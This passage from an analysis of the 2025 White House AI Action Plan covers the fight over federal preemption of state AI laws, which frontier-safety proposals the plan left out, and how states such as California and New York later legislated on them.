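Groups that wanted less regulation also got only part of what they asked for. Alliance for the Future's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025) called for "permissionless" AI development, and large companies asked for federal law to override state AI laws (preemption). Three months before the plan, Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, criticized AI companies in the talk *The White House AI Action Plan* (2025) for undermining state action through this kind of lobbying.

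Preemption on that scale requires an act of Congress, as licensing does. At the start of July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the House's ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. The plan, released three weeks later, included only the condition on states' AI-related funding, a much weaker substitute.

*Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, an Institute for Law & AI commentary by Bullock (2025), argued that the plan had wisely rejected the moratorium's "maximalist position". Bullock also found it hard to identify any significant AI-related federal funding that states received, so the threat to withhold it had little force. The plan separately asks the Federal Communications Commission to evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with the agency's work under the Communications Act. Bullock doubted that a telecommunications law could override many state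 AI laws.

The vague wording could still discourage state lawmakers. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports told TechTarget that the plan created confusion about which funds were at risk. The American Enterprise Institute warned that much depended on the meaning of "burdensome". It added that conservatives had long objected when Washington used money to override states, as with the Medicaid expansion under Obama. Supporters of preemption wanted more than the plan offered. R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* said Congress needed to act because a later administration could easily undo the president's policies.

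Both sides therefore lost requests that needed a statute, but the White House tried to get around Congress only on state rules, using funding conditions and telecommunications law. It abandoned a reporting system that had already begun to work.

### Whether the plan binds any developer

The plan's provisions on AI risk place no requirements on companies for developing frontier models. The duties the plan does create, on DNA orders and secure data centers, apply to grant recipients, their suppliers and government contractors.

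The plan gave safety groups tests, research and preparation, all of which the government could do itself or with willing companies. Better framing would probably not have won them more. Van Beek and the Center for AI Policy both argued from national security, but Van Beek's proposals for compulsory measures fared no better than ControlAI's warning about human extinction.

### What became of the rejected ideas

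States adopted several of the omitted proposals. In September 2025, two months after the plan, California enacted SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, the limit Van Beek had proposed. Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, in 2026 and added compulsory audits.

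Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that the three states' transparency provisions are "remarkably similar", which weakens the complaint that state laws create a confusing patchwork. None of the three laws requires a license. Ball considers frontier safety the best-drafted area of state AI law, and sees more problems in rules on deepfakes, pricing and chatbots that offer mental health support.

The federal campaign against state AI laws continued after the plan. Trump had called for a single federal framework when he presented it, but in October 2025 Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Be It Enacted* (2025) that his doubts about the politics of preemption had grown. In December, Trump signed an order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and put some states' broadband money at risk. This threat was more substantial than the plan's because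 broadband grants to states are large. The Future of Life Institute, which opposes preemption, called the order "fairly weak" without support from Congress. The institute says the White House used its March 2026 legislative recommendations to ask Congress to write the moratorium into law.

The administration began voluntary testing of frontier models for cyber risks later in 2026, but it still doesn't require developers to take part. Companies have moved further than the administration. OpenAI, for example, wanted only a voluntary partnership in March 2025 but has since proposed annual outside audits for large frontier developers, mandatory reporting of critical incidents, and whistleblower protections.

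The bills in Congress on chip location, DNA screening and CAISI's legal status would extend measures already in the plan. The draft closest to a rejected request would have CAISI license private organizations to audit models. This would create the auditors that the Center for AI Policy's proposal needed, but would not by itself require developers to hire them.
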